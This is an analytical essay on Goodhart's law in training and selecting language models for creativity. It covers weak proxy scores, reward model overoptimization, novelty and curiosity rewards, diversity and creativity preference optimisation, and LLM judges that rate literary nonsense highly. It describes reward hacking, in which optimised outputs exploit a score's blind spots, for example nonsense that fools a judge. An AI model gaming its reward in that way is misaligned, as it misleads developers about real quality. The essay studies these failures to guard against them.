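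*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum reply, objects that regressional Goodhart is only the error one should expect from any imperfect correlation, while Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection to the name is fair, since higher scores still mean better results on average. But the reply also concedes that the size of the error can be unintuitive, and for creativity scores the error is very large.

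### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose that score and quality both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at r. Then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × e

where e stands for everything about the text that the score misses, and is independent of the score. The highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 on average. Choosing by score favours no particular value of e, so e averages zero in the chosen text, and the expected quality is 3.24 × r.

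| Texts to choose from | Average top score | Expected quality, r = 0.07 | Expected quality, r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.34 | 2.43 |

The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories. With that correlation, the top-scoring story out of 1,000 would be expected to score 3.24 standard deviations above average but be only 0.23 above average in quality, at about the 59th percentile. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be at about the 95th. Correcting for noise in the readers' ratings would raise the first story's expected quality to between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations above average, which is still a small gain from choosing among 1,000 stories.

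Using a better score improves the result far more than generating a longer list of candidates. Choosing the best of three stories with a score that has a 0.5 correlation with creativity gives a better result on average than choosing the best of a million with a score that has a 0.07 correlation. Computing power makes it easy to generate a million stories, so developers may be tempted to do that instead of looking for a better score.

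### When the top scorers are nonsense

The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an error. With normal errors, the effect is weak. With some thick-tailed distributions, however, very large errors can be more common than equally extreme values of the goal. Score and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing a higher score from that group tends to give a worse result.

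Creativity scores are likely to have errors of this kind because they reward text that is rare in people's answers, distant in meaning or improbable in wording, and nonsense has all three traits. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts are nonsense with a quality of −3, and that the score ranks them above every readable text. For the other 99%, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, as before.

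| Texts to choose from | Chance that the top scorer is nonsense | Expected quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | about 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −3.0 |

In an invented example where a score ranks all nonsense at the very top, choosing the highest-scoring of ten texts improves the result, but choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred makes it much worse than picking one at random. A real score won't rank all nonsense that high, but if it ranked only some there, the result would still rise and then fall as the number of texts grows.

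A similar rise and fall occurs in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used one reward model in place of human raters and trained others to imitate it. As a language model's answers were optimised against an imitation, their scores from the original rose at first and later fell.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this failure is hard to foresee. The failure doesn't occur in typical outputs, so someone who checks a score on typical texts will find that the score works. The failure appears only when optimisation moves the outputs beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation.

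### Programs that explore

Researchers met these problems long before language models could write stories, when they tried to make programs explore by rewarding novelty. In the late 2000s, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to navigate a maze. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, the obvious reward, closeness to the exit, draws the robots into the dead ends and keeps them there.

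Lehman and Stanley therefore left the exit out of the reward. Their method, novelty search, rewarded a robot for ending up far from where other robots had ended up, including some from earlier generations. In the harder of two mazes, 39 of 40 runs of novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit, compared with 3 of 40 runs when the reward was closeness to the exit.

Rewarding novelty worked better than a reward that was supposed to measure success directly, partly because the maze's walls limited where robots could finish. Once robots had finished in all the easy places, reaching a new one took skill. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search seldom found the exit. Writing is more like the open maze, because a system can always produce another meaningless sentence that nobody has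 written.

Yuri Burda and colleagues ran into the problem of noise in their 2018 *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents predicted what they would see next and received a reward equal to the prediction error, so they sought out whatever they predicted badly. In one experiment, the researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent switch it to a random picture. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so it kept earning rewards from the television and took far longer to learn its way to the goal. Rewarding a language model for high perplexity has the same defect, since random text always remains improbable.

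Jürgen Schmidhuber had already suggested in 1991 that an agent should be rewarded for improving its predictions. If its error falls from 10 to 4 while it studies something, it gets a reward of 6. It gets nothing for studying random pictures, because its error stays at 10. This deals with noise if the agent can measure its own progress accurately, but it doesn't stop the agent from making steady progress on something learnable but worthless, such as memorising a telephone directory entry by entry.

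OMNI, a 2023 method by Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune, addresses this remaining problem. It uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and the agent practises the interesting ones on which it is making progress. The researchers tested OMNI in a survival game, where they padded the task list with tedious repetitions and tasks the agent could not do. Agents learned more with OMNI than with learning progress alone.

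OMNI relies on the judge to assess what is interesting, so it inherits any blind spots the judge has. The agents in the game wrote nothing for the judge to read, so they had little opportunity to exploit those blind spots. A language model that writes stories for an LLM judge has more opportunity, because the judge reads every story.

### Training for variety

Training a language model on people's preferences tends to make its answers more alike, and the mathematics helps explain why. If a developer rewards only high scores, the model can do no better than give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is then

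new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose two plots were equally likely before training and earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. With β = 0.1, the first plot becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.02, it becomes about 148 times as likely, although the reward model scarcely preferred it.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the examples a model learns from. Standard preference training samples many answers, scores them with a reward model, and trains the language model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Their version trains it to prefer the rarest answer from a group of high scorers over the most common answer from a group of low scorers. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30% of that range, the preferred answer is the rarest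 of those that score at least 7. In the experiments, they measured rarity by the answer's probability under the model, by word frequency, or by an LLM judge's assessment.

In one experiment, researchers asked models 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. GPT-4o gave only 38 different occupations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of different answers, averaged over the three attributes, was 24% before the researchers trained it. The share fell to 9% after standard preference training and rose to 54% with the best version of the new method. The abstract describes this as 45.6% more diversity, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points between the two training methods. The new method produced about six times as many different answers as standard preference training.

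The best version gave roughly 6,500 different occupations. The US government's standard classification has fewer than 900, so some of the variety is probably in the wording. The researchers rewarded this version for infrequent attributes and then counted how many different ones it gave, so the measure of success was close to the reward.

For stories, the model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and the original Llama then wrote stories from those words. With the threshold at 30%, the keyword lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than after standard preference training. The abstract calls this an increase in story diversity, but the gain in the finished stories was only about 15%.

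| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Standard preference training | 708 | 0.1638 |
| Diverse training, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| Diverse training, 30% threshold | 814 | 0.1600 |
| Diverse training, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, variety kept rising as the threshold loosened, but at 50% the quality score fell well below that of the untrained model. With a moderate threshold, the method worked as intended, producing more varied stories than the untrained model at nearly the same score. But the reward model that graded the stories had also sorted the keyword lists for training. The researchers report no human ratings alongside these scores, so it is unclear whether people would find the stories as good.

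### Training for creativity

*Creative Preference Optimization* trains a model on answers that people wrote for psychological creativity tests and that human raters had already scored. The model learns to prefer the higher-rated of two answers, and a pair counts for more in training if the preferred answer also scores well on diversity, novelty, surprise or quality. Diversity is the answer's semantic distance from other preferred answers. Surprise is calculated from another model's probabilities, and quality is scored by a reward model.

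The novelty formula measures how far apart the words of an answer are in meaning, then takes the absolute difference between that figure and the figure for other preferred answers. An unusually repetitive answer can therefore count as novel.

This is less of a problem because the formulas only change the weight of answers that people had already preferred. Random letters would score very well on surprise, but hardly any rater would have preferred them. The two methods protect against nonsense in similar ways, one with a reward threshold and the other with human ratings.

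The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each version did best on the measure it was trained for, as one would expect. Adding the quality reward raised quality but lowered the score on the targeted measure.

Participants who didn't know that AI had written the texts also compared sentence completions from the trained models with completions from four other models, including GPT-4o. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise won more often than any of those four. Adding quality to the reward made the results slightly worse.

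This is a real but small success, because the participants had no part in the reward and still preferred the result. The study collected 320 comparisons from four prompts on a single task, across 20 pairings of models. With about 16 comparisons per pairing, a model would need to win 13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Sentence completions are also much shorter than the stories on which automatic judges have done badly.

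Some of the training data came from tests of malevolent creativity, which ask for harmful ideas. The researchers noticed that the trained models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt had not asked for them. The creativity scores did not measure this side effect.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on whole stories to train a story-writing model. The reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing between stories, and agrees with human judgements of creativity 68% of the time. The paper reports that the trained story model beats strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in overall story quality. A reward that disagrees with people about a third of the time can still improve a weak model, because the errors may cancel out over many stories. But if the errors consistently favour something, such as ornate prose, training will push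 the story model towards it.

### A game with a correct answer

Another approach is to train without creativity scores. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game. One player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words on the board and away from the rest. For example, "platform" could connect "chair", "altar" and "stage".

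The model gives the clue, another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) guesses, and the reward is

share of targets guessed − share of non-targets guessed − share of guesses that aren't on the board

If the board has those three targets and two other words, and the partner guesses two targets and one other word, the reward is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. A perfect round earns 1. A meaningless clue earns little because it doesn't help the partner guess. The model could still learn clues that work only with this partner, which would be a private code more than a creative association.

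After training, the largest model, with eight billion parameters, improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, mostly by small amounts. The judge's score for creativity in short stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86, and its score for longer stories rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. In 100 attempts at the DAT, which have room for 1,000 words in total, the model used 283 different words, up from 259. It did somewhat worse outside the creativity measures, solving 20 of 30 competition mathematics problems, down from 24.

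The two smaller models became less varied. The number of different words in their DAT lists fell from 201 to 101 for one and from 158 to 106 for the other, though both improved on most of the reasoning tests. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the effect of the training depends on model size, but with one model of each size, that is only a reasonable guess. They also didn't run a comparison that would separate the effect of word association from that of reinforcement learning in general.

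The creativity scores came from answer keys, formulas and an LLM judge, so we don't know whether readers would notice the improvement. They could easily miss a difference of 0.6 points out of 100.

### Prose that impresses machines

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how LLM judges rate writing that makes less and less sense. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, he began with a plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

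The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings. One of the most extreme versions, which they rated highly, included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect appeared in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even with reasoning switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models assessed it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

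These phrases have many features that creativity proxies reward. The words are far apart in meaning, the combinations are rare, and each word is hard to predict from the ones before. A model trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write this way, and Heilig warns that the preference could pass from one generation of models to the next, since companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work. His tests don't establish where the preference came from. It could come from training with LLM judges or from a lot of bad experimental verse in the training data.

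Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's work, agreed that nonsense can bypass a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. Some readers admire writing they can't understand. Testing his suggestion would require giving human readers the same texts without saying where they came from. Heilig's results had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported them in March 2026.

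After Heilig published an earlier version of his tests in August 2025, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If he is right, a good result from repeating the tests with those phrases would no longer be evidence of the model's taste.

The problem appears to extend beyond strange vocabulary. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature surveys written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an LLM judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap implies that a human draft would win about one comparison in 280,000. The judge did better on the simpler question of whether a draft covered the expected papers. Its scores on that question correlated with the experts' at 0.55.

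This result comes from literature reviews and may not hold for fiction, and the judge had not been calibrated against expert ratings. Still, anyone who used it to choose between drafts would have rejected nearly all of the experts' favorites. Such judges are easy to trust because they explain their verdicts well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that these explanations often seem plausible even when they are wrong. It also notes that the judges tend to interpret the criteria in their own way and that small changes to a text can reverse their verdicts.

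### Keeping a proxy useful

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observes that some forms of the problem are unavoidable because they follow from the nature of metrics. Developers can still keep the damage small. A score is safest on the kind of text people have already checked it on, but every round of training changes the kind of text the model produces.

Optimizing only moderately for the proxy also helps. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, a weight of 0.5 on each creativity measure mostly gave the largest gains, and higher weights added little or made the results slightly worse. Stopping early gives up some of the possible improvement, but later gains in the score are the least likely to reflect real gains in creativity.

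A separate check of appropriateness can remove much of the nonsense that would otherwise score highly. In the invented example above, suppose a check rejects nine out of ten nonsense texts and passes everything else. The highest-scoring of 100 texts that pass then has an expected quality of about 0.8, up from −1.4. But with 1,000 texts that pass, there is about a 64% chance that at least one is nonsense, and expected quality falls to about −1.3. A stronger search therefore needs a stricter check, which will also reject more of the strange texts that are good.

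Developers should keep at least one measure out of training and selection, because a rise in the score they optimised is weak evidence that the model improved. Ideally, that measure is new ratings from people who haven't seen the earlier outputs. A new formula is a weaker safeguard if it rewards the same features as the old one. For example, semantic distance and perplexity both reward nonsense.

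Whether human readers notice a flaw in the score depends on which texts they read. If 1% of the outputs are nonsense, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time. If the score favours nonsense, the 50 highest-scoring outputs would reveal the problem at once. Even a useful score will correlate less with human ratings within this group, because the scores differ so little. A correlation of 0.5 among all texts shrinks to about 0.23 within the top-scoring tenth. A clearly negative correlation there would be a reason to stop optimising.
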